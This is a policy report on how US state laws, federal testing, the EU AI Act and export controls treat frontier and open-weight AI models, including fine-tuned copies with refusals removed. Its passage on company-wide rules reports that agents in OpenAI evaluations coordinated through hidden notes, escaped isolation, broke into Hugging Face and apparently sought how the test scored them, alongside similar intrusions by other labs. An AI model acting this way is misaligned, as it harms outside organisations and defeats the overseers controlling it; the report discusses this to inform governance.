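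Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, tell the state about serious incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish a safety plan that describes how they decide that a model has become dangerous, what they do about the danger, how they use outside testers and how they protect unreleased weights. The plan also covers their internal use of their models. A company can rewrite its plan at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

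The table compares the laws. For California and New York, it uses the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. For Illinois, it uses the summary of the signed law in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
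| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety plans and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after learning enough to believe it happened | 72 hours after learning enough to believe it happened |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
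| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

These fines apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up that trained a model above the compute threshold would have to report an incident, but the attorney general could not impose these fines if it failed to. The fines are also small, since $1 million is only 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer, so the threat of bad publicity may matter more than the money.

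Illinois is the only one of the three to require audits. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars financial ties between auditor and developer, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and requires the developer to publish a redacted report within 30 days. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and followed its own plan, but does not have to decide whether the plan was good enough or the model was safe. New York's legislators dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act during negotiations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A later bill in the New York State Senate would add checks by outside verifiers.

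The laws also address a narrow set of harms. A "catastrophic risk" must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. Synthetic abuse images, phishing and other harms that build up across many small cases fall outside the definition.

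### After the weights are public

All three laws define deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights clearly fits this definition, so a large developer that publishes a frontier model must release the same summaries of its risk assessments as a closed competitor. Since anyone can modify a published model, a serious assessment would presumably consider altered copies, but the laws do not explicitly require this. An earlier New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act required developers to consider whether someone could use their model to create another frontier model that increased the risk.

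The definition of catastrophic risk contains a limited version of the marginal-risk test. A developer can disregard information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model, the laws' term for a general-purpose model. A developer can therefore excuse a dangerous answer by pointing to a textbook, but not by pointing to another company's open model. This seems a sensible way to stop each release from justifying the next, although it may burden a developer whose model adds nothing to what people can already download.

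After release, the main continuing duty is to report any incident "pertaining to" one of the developer's frontier models, which seems to include incidents involving somebody else's copy. But the deadline starts only when the developer learns of the incident, and none of the laws requires it to look for incidents. A company that runs a closed model may find evidence of an attack in its own logs, while the publisher of an open model may first learn of one from the news. Hochul acknowledged the problem when she signed the RAISE Act. Her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), lets a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated party has modified the model.

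These laws do not require a developer to patch a published model or trace its copies, and the duty to explain how it secures weights covers only unreleased ones. Someone who alters a copy will usually have no obligations under these laws. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes it, and a user then removes its refusals with another 10^21. The altered model is still a frontier model, but the user supplied only about 1/200,000 of the computing power. The laws define a frontier developer by the computing power that person used, so the user does not appear to qualify as one.

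New York's Act also states that a large developer may still argue that someone else caused the harm. With an open model, someone else often will have caused it, and that person may be impossible to find.

### SB 1047 and liability for altered copies

In 2024, California's legislature tried to make developers responsible for what other people did to their models, through a bill called SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before releasing one, a developer had to take reasonable care to prevent it from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. This duty also applied to "covered model derivatives". If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

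The bill's definition of derivatives included exact copies, copies combined with other software and copies fine-tuned cheaply. Responsibility would have passed to the person fine-tuning the model only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Removing a model's refusals costs far less, so the original developer would have kept responsibility for nearly all the altered copies that worried the bill's supporters.

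A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have led to a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million, ten times the current maximums in New York and Illinois.

The argument for this liability is that the developer is the last party the state can find that is also able to prevent the harm. A developer can foresee that users will cheaply fine-tune published weights, and it can test for the risk by removing the safeguards from its own model before release and measuring what the altered model can do. If the law ignored altered copies, a developer could comply by training its model to refuse harmful requests, even though any user could remove those refusals in an afternoon. The standard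 was also reasonable care, so a developer that tested thoroughly and took sensible precautions would not have been liable merely because a criminal misused its model.

Opponents replied that developers cannot supervise the strangers who use their models. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI investor, compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that the law should regulate the applications. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in Fortune in August 2024 that the bill would penalise developers for misuse they could not control and discourage open release. Nobody had yet established what reasonable care meant for a general-purpose model, so a cautious company might also have kept its weights private even when the danger was slight.

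Ng's comparison is weakest for the harms that the bill covered. A bomb-maker can buy a motor anywhere, but someone trying to make a biological weapon may lack the expert help that a model could provide. The objection about control is harder to answer. If Casper and colleagues are right that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, a developer whose model is dangerous without safeguards can do little beyond filtering the training data and withholding the weights. Above some level of danger, a duty of reasonable care over derivatives therefore becomes a ban on open release. People who thought models would soon reach that level tended to see this as the point of the bill, while those who thought it remote saw mainly the loss of useful releases.

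Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but his main objection was that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He asked three academics, including Li, to advise on what to do instead. Their working group's findings, published as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), emphasised transparency and reporting. Senator Scott Wiener, who had sponsored SB 1047, then added those ideas to SB 53 (MultiState, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*), which did not bring back liability for derivatives.

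### Choosing a threshold

Bommasani and colleagues discuss four kinds of threshold a legislature could use to decide which developers to regulate, and give an example of each from an older field of law.

| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | US workplaces with ten or fewer employees need not keep certain injury records |
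| The cost of making the model | Training compute | The Clean Air Act requires permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year |
| The model itself | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| Its effect on the world | Number of commercial users | The EU examines online platforms with 45 million monthly users more closely |

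The Clean Air Act example comes from a programme to protect places where the air is already fairly clean. Plants in certain industries, such as chemicals, need a permit if they emit or could emit 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. For other plants the threshold is 250 tons. Officials can estimate a plant's potential emissions from its design before it starts operating, just as a developer can estimate training compute before a training run. But emissions are the pollution itself, while compute is only an input to a model that may or may not be dangerous, so the Clean Air Act threshold is closer to one based on effects than to one based on cost.

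Legislators need a quantity that developers can know early enough to comply with the rule. A company knows its training compute early, but it learns its test scores only after training and its user numbers only after release. A rule about training data is useless if the developer finds out only after training that the rule applies. People also need to agree on how to measure the quantity, and somebody outside the company needs to be able to verify it. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and many did nothing.

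Training compute does fairly well on all three questions, which helps explain its popularity. It is weakest as an indicator of danger. Better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computing power, and a company can improve a finished model by giving it more computing power for each answer. Distillation also makes compute harder to count, because a small training run may draw on the results of a huge one.

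A threshold of 10^26 operations can miss influential open models. A common rough estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights active at each step, multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text). DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024 and one of the most influential open models of its time. That gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is about a thirtieth of the threshold in the state laws. It is also below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

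Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best as an easy first filter, and that other measures should be used to decide which developers need closer scrutiny. Thresholds based on tests or effects fit the purpose better, but nobody has settled which tests to trust. Users of open models are also particularly hard to count.

SB 53 selects developers by compute and revenue rather than by a measure of danger. This spares small firms the cost of writing safety plans, but it also exempts a small company with a very dangerous model from most of the law. The legislature acknowledged this, finding that such models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that new legislation might then be necessary. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

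### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies directly, with triggers such as a company's total spending on AI research and development. A company could not escape such a rule by splitting its work into several models below a compute threshold. Small developers would know they were exempt. The duties could also cover practices that aren't specific to one model, such as security against theft, the handling of experiments and how managers respond to warnings from staff.

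Bommasani and colleagues are sceptical of general measures of company size. Anthropic and OpenAI may look small by headcount, while an enormous bank that is only trying out AI would look important. Measuring spending on AI research would avoid overstating the bank's importance, but it could still understate that of a company such as DeepSeek when it produces a powerful model cheaply. A rule for companies also binds only the company, so it controls published weights no better than a rule for models does.

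The case for company-wide rules is stronger for what happens before release. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May. Agents in evaluations of an unreleased model had struggled with their assigned tasks and begun to leave notes for one another in an internal software repository. Over time the notes became a kind of message board where the agents shared partial attacks and divided up work.

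METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the break-in independently. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them.

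None of this required an outsider to have a copy of the weights. OpenAI ran the agents on systems it controlled and could stop them, so the break-in is a much clearer point source than anything a user later does with a downloaded model. Nolan reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed intrusions into other organisations during security tests. In Meta's case, an outside testing company had accidentally given the model internet access.

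SB 53 was in force at the time, but it fits such an event poorly. Developers must publish a report on a model when they deploy it to others, so an unreleased model has none. An intrusion that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage counts as a critical safety incident only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the Hugging Face break-in qualifies. The requirement that large developers send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use may be more useful. Those summaries are confidential, so the public cannot tell how informative they are.

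### Federal testing for closed models

The federal government has focused on the weeks just before a model's release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government early access to their most advanced models for cybersecurity tests. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests used to decide may be classified.

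Officials presented the resulting framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on 4 August. They did not plan to publish it, so most of what is known comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. A developer can submit such a model for up to 30 days before release. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and even the developer's staff have limited access. Officials asked for models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

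Unlike most proposals, the limit on staff access affects what a company does with a model before the public can use it. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's agents began coordinating while the company was still testing an unreleased model, before any review of a nearly finished model would have started.

The framework excludes open models, and it separately states that nothing in it should restrict open models that developers have already released. Restricting a model after release is mostly futile, but not testing an open model before release gives up an opportunity that officials cannot recover. Once the weights are published, anyone can download and test them, so officials do not need the developer's cooperation, but by then they can only warn people about what the model can do.

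That position may already have changed. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot easily check whether officials made the change or how they define that level.

### Why officials left open models out

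The administration's full reasoning is not public. One practical reason is that the framework depends on companies wanting a good relationship with the US government, and many of the strongest open models come from China. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, said the framework was never the right tool for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. He sees restricting the use of Chinese models as a separate question of access and government purchasing. Officials have considered several such restrictions, including export licences and an order that would make US companies hosting Chinese models accept liability for security breaches.

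Competition may be another reason for excluding open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than it feared Chinese competition. A month's delay and an expensive secure environment are a relatively small burden for a large closed developer, but they could be a serious one for a smaller American company whose open model competes with free Chinese ones. Excluding open models lets the smaller company catch up faster.

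Several open-weight companies also see a disadvantage in the exemption. Nolan reports that some fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. They are also unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily. A bank choosing between two suppliers might well treat a completed federal review as a mark of quality, even though a review under the framework does not guarantee quality.

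The main security objection is that the rules exempt open models, for which a mistake is hardest to correct. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thinks the exemption could even help Chinese open-source companies. Including American open models would not solve that problem, because Moonshot and Alibaba could still release theirs without a review. But it would give American developers and the operators of vulnerable software some warning before a domestic release. The case for including them therefore depends on how often they are the first to offer the public a dangerous ability, because a month of testing achieves much less if a Chinese model with the same ability is already available.

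Other critics object to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only technology companies have read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing regime. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to handle oversight and has co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would place it under a civilian-led federal framework. The state laws look more transparent, since anyone can read the duties they impose and much of what the companies publish.

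### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Trump. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies are to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has milestones in December 2026 and January 2027, so there are no results to judge yet.

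The accord sets commitments for companies, while the testing framework applies to closed models. Meta and Nvidia both publish weights, and a decision to publish could in principle go through their controls and auditors before it becomes irreversible. An auditor could also examine how a developer isolates agents during tests, which the Hugging Face break-in showed to be a weakness. But a company can ignore its auditor without breaking any law, and the Chinese developers of leading open models have not signed the accord.

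## The EU AI Act: open-source exemptions and duties for those who modify models

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models whether or not their weights are public, and it applies to any developer whose models reach the EU market, wherever the developer is based. It exempts smaller open releases from some paperwork, but not the most capable models. The Act also has a rule for people who modify somebody else's model, but it currently affects almost nobody because it normally applies only when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so it normally falls outside the rule.

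### Duties of model providers

Under the Act, the "provider" of a model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the rules. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on the guidelines.

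The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Models that do one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, do not qualify. The Stack reported that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had identified at least 201 models above this compute threshold and another 126 that might be.

The Act sets a second threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the one in the American state laws. It presumes that a model above this threshold is among the most advanced and classes it as having "systemic risk", which brings further duties.

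| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Free and open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
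| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold, which may be before training starts. It can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones despite the computing power used to train it. But the Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have eliminated the risk, which is sensible for open-weight models because users can remove many safeguards. The Commission could also put a model below the threshold, such as DeepSeek-V3, into the systemic-risk class because of its abilities or reach.

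Uploading a model to a public repository counts as putting it on the market, and the developer who uploads it, not the repository, is the provider. A foreign developer can avoid a provider's duties if its terms clearly exclude the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider, even if it did not change the weights.

### What the open-source exemption is worth

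The Commission justifies the exemption partly on the grounds that open models contribute to research and innovation. It also reasons that a developer who publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information is already fairly transparent. However, published weights reveal little about the training data, so the copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory.

To qualify for the exemption, a provider has to let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. Licences do not qualify if they allow only research or non-commercial use, or if they require companies to seek extra permission once they have a certain number of users. The provider also loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own website and charges for access or shows paid advertisements there. It may still sell optional support.

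De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, criticised the Act for leaving "free and open-source" ambiguous. If the term required developers to publish their training data, most open-weight models would lose the exemption. If it required only the weights, some capable and risky models might escape scrutiny. The Commission interpreted the term leniently on training data but strictly on the licence. A dangerous model can therefore still qualify for the exemption if it took fewer than 10^25 operations to train and the Commission has not classified it as a systemic risk.

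But the exemption has little to do with safety. These rules don't require providers to test models without systemic risk for misuse, whether the models are open or closed. A small developer of an open model that lost the exemption would have to produce more documentation but would not have to make the model safer.

### The Code of Practice once the weights are public

Independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice to give providers a straightforward way to show that they comply. The EU published it on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. For companies that sign, the Commission mainly checks whether they follow the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when setting fines. Companies that do not sign have to show by other means how they comply, and may receive more requests for information.

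Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Mistral, a French company, publishes the weights of some of its models. PPC Land reported in July 2025 that Meta had declined to sign.

An open-weight provider whose model has no systemic risk needs little from the Code beyond its copyright chapter, because it is exempt from most of the duties that the transparency chapter helps providers meet. If the model has systemic risk, the safety and security chapter applies too. De Gregorio describes the commitments in the Code's third draft, which include assessing risks, reducing them by technical means, protecting the weights from thieves and insiders, and monitoring the model once it is on the market. He argues that many of these measures lose their effect once the weights are public. The table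 draws on his analysis and that of Tse and colleagues.

| Measure | While the developer keeps the weights | After it publishes them |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Can delay or stop a release | Can only inform users and later releases |
| Protection against theft | Keeps the model under control | Has no purpose for that model |
| Limits on who may use the model, and how much | Apply to every customer | Absent from private copies |
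| Monitoring of use | Possible through the developer's logs | Depends on outside reports |
| Watermarks in the model's output | The developer can add them | Users can remove them or leave them out |
| Correction of a flaw | Reaches every customer | Reaches users who install it |

An open-weight provider's legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risks continues after release. The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run and throughout its use, and expects the provider to meet this duty for that whole period. In practice, the provider can follow outside research, publish corrections and warn users. The Commission can also order a recall, but for an open model this would only remove the official download.

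### More than a third of the original compute

Under the Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when the person doing it becomes a provider. An earlier draft of the guidelines, quoted by PYMNTS, called this "a difficult question with potentially large economic implications". In the final version, a modifier becomes a provider only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original training compute as an indicator of such a change. The law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025) that this threshold applies only to outsiders. When the original developer fine-tunes its own model, it still counts as the same model, and the developer's duties stay the same.

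For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations. The guidelines accept the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token, so training a model with 400 billion weights on 12.5 trillion tokens would take 3 × 10^25 operations. Someone who continued to train all its weights would cross the threshold after about 4.2 trillion more tokens, a third as many as the developer used.

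A modifier who neither knows nor can estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models. In the example, the fixed threshold is a third of the one that applies to a modifier who knows or can estimate the figure.

An ordinary fine-tune uses far less compute than either threshold. Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of Alpaca, the Stanford adaptation of LLaMA, at less than $600. A generous estimate assumes that the researchers spent all of it on chips rented at $1 an hour. If each chip performed 150 trillion operations a second in practice, as in an example in the guidelines, 600 hours of chip time would provide about 3.2 × 10^20 operations, or 1/31,000 of the 10^25 threshold.

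Alpaca started from a much smaller model than the one in the example, and fine-tuning a larger model on the same text takes more computing power. But even training all 400 billion weights on a billion tokens would take 2.4 × 10^21 operations, about 1/4,000 of the threshold.

### Why cheap changes fall outside the rule

The high threshold for becoming a provider protects the many companies that adapt models for their own use. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances". A Commission spokesperson quoted by The Stack pointed out that many European businesses do not develop general-purpose models. If a hospital had to take on a provider's duties each time it taught a model medical vocabulary, it might buy a closed service instead.

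The Commission measures a modification by its compute because one that uses a lot of compute has probably changed the model significantly and used a lot of new data, which is relevant to copyright. The threshold is a fraction of the original model's training compute because the same modification takes more operations on a larger model, so a fixed number would treat users of large and small models differently. The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the threshold today and presents it as a rule mainly for the future.

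The weakness of this reasoning is that a small modification can also change the risk significantly. Suppose one company trains the model in the example on five trillion tokens of harmless legal and scientific text and sells the result. It becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and takes on all the duties in the last column of the table. Someone else who removes the model's refusals in an afternoon and publishes the altered weights does not become a provider under the one-third test.

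The guidelines leave the Commission some room to act in such a case because the compute figure is only an indicator. The test is whether the change is significant, including for systemic risk, and the Commission could argue that removing the safeguards of a very capable model meets it. The Commission would still have to find whoever removed them, and that person might fall outside the rules because the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Other parts of the Act may apply to some altered models. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports a ban on AI systems that generate such images, in force since 2 December 2026.

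When someone uses little compute to modify one of the most capable models, the original provider seems to be responsible for the change. The Commission justifies regulating large modifications partly on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how they will change the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee that users will remove a model's refusals and should include that in its own risk assessment, as California's SB 1047 would have required of developers. But the Commission's guidelines do not state this duty explicitly, and nobody has tested it in court.

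Distillation opens another gap. A company that trains a model on a larger model's answers must count the compute used to generate those answers, unless they are publicly accessible, but not the compute another developer used to train the larger model. Its model can therefore gain much of the ability of a model above the 10^25 threshold while staying well below it. By contrast, a company that merges the weights of existing models must count the compute that went into all of them.

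De Gregorio would rely less on compute and more on demonstrated abilities. His example of a trigger is a model that consistently writes successful attacks on critical software flaws. He suggests labels that state a model's known offensive abilities, and legal protection or tax credits for developers who follow good practice. He also proposes publishing most of a model while keeping its most sensitive components behind identity checks, though he admits this is technically difficult.

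A trigger based on a model's abilities would fit the danger much better than the one-third rule, because it would treat alterations with the same effect alike, however much compute they took. But testing altered models would be difficult, because people who deliberately remove safeguards have no reason to submit their work for evaluation. It would be more practical to apply the trigger to the original model, tested with its safeguards removed, because one evaluation would then cover many of the later copies.

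### Model cards, use policies and licences

Most modifiers have no provider duties, so the developer reaches them largely through documents. A model card describes what a model can do and its known limits. An acceptable-use policy lists the uses the developer forbids, and a licence sets the legal terms for using, changing and passing on the weights. The training summary that the EU requires should also reach people who download the model. The law firm Slaughter and May advises that providers must post it on their own website and wherever they distribute the model publicly.

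*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. It found a model card for 498, an explicit licence for 425 and an acceptable-use policy for only 106.

About three-quarters of the models had some safety information, though it was often vague. A typical model card might warn that the model could produce harmful content without describing a test or the conditions in which the safeguards fail. Many developers also don't say whether they trained on another model's outputs, so users cannot tell where a model's refusals came from. Popular models were no better documented than obscure ones, but documentation did vary by developer. Meta and Google used more safety terms than Alibaba did for its Qwen models. These comparisons rely on keyword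 counts, which cannot distinguish a serious evaluation from a stock warning.

The use policies also have legal problems. Of the 500 models, 223 carried the Apache 2.0 licence and 63 the MIT licence, which both give everyone broad rights to use and change what they download. A separate policy that forbids certain uses conflicts with those rights, and Chae and colleagues think the licence will often prevail. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards do not mention it, and most of the models carry the Apache licence. American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that users never had proper notice of. It is also unsettled whether copyright, the legal basis of most open-source licences, covers model weights.

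Even with a sound licence, the developer has to discover the breach and identify who is responsible. This is realistic when a host or a company selling a product breaks the terms, but much less so when someone is running a private copy. A repository could remove an altered model that breaks the original licence. The Commission enforces the Act's duties on providers, not the licence terms that developers set for their users.

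Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would record which models a model descends from, where its safety training came from and how it performs under attack. They also propose standard use policies, and licences written for open weights that would make those policies binding. The card could help users avoid weakening a model's safeguards by accident, but it would not stop deliberate misuse.

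A developer can add some safety restrictions to a model's licence without losing the open-source exemption. The guidelines initially allow almost no restrictions on use, but later accept specific safety terms for applications that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. A developer could probably ban the use of its model to design biological weapons and keep the exemption, but would lose it by adopting a non-commercial licence like the one Cohere uses.

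Long policies that forbid many lawful uses are harder to judge, but the Commission is more permissive than the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software and does not allow a licence to exclude any field of use. Models with systemic risk are not exempt, whatever their licence.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b three days after that cut-off, so the later deadline does not apply to it.

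The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August.

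According to Mondaq, one set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training summaries or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders cannot tell how many publish weights. An open-weight developer would have little to report if asked how it monitors use after release.

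In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins their agents carried out during security tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree over whether the Act covers the break-ins, because it has exemptions for research and the models were still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during tests, but argued that they do once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

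KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November and had not penalised either company by early December. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A spokesperson for the Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

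There is no public sign of a case against anyone who modified another company's model. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models, which might alert it to such cases.

In an open letter, several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell ask the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Both the 10^25 presumption and the one-third rule depend on compute figures that companies estimate themselves, with a permitted error of 30%. Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders check only part of such an estimate, because they can count the weights but must get the number of training tokens from the developer.

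## Export controls and proposed bans on published weights

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. The United States issued such a control for closed model weights in January 2025 and withdrew it before companies had to comply. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter cutting off foreign access to two closed models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide within hours. China proposed controls on its own most capable models that October. None of these measures is meant to recall weights that are already public. A ban on releasing or downloading open weights would go further, but it would face legal objections in the United States and could not reach existing copies or foreign developers.

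### The January 2025 rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of items that companies need a licence to export to some or all countries. In its last days, the Biden administration added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to this list. The addition was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also capped exports of advanced chips to many countries. The 10^26 threshold came from an executive order President Biden signed in 2023, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

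A developer would have needed a licence to transfer the weights of such a model to a foreign company, but could still have sold foreign customers access to the running model.

The rule did not cover published weights. American export rules generally do not apply to information that is already public, and BIS also judged that the economic and social benefits of unlicensed publication outweighed the risks at the time. Oddly, this meant a company would have needed a licence to give its weights to one foreign partner, but not to publish them for everyone in the world. The distinction makes sense if the aim is to preserve an American lead over China, because only secret weights are part of that lead, but it makes much less sense if the aim is to prevent misuse.

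The licences were never tested. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

### A letter to one supplier

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an order to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

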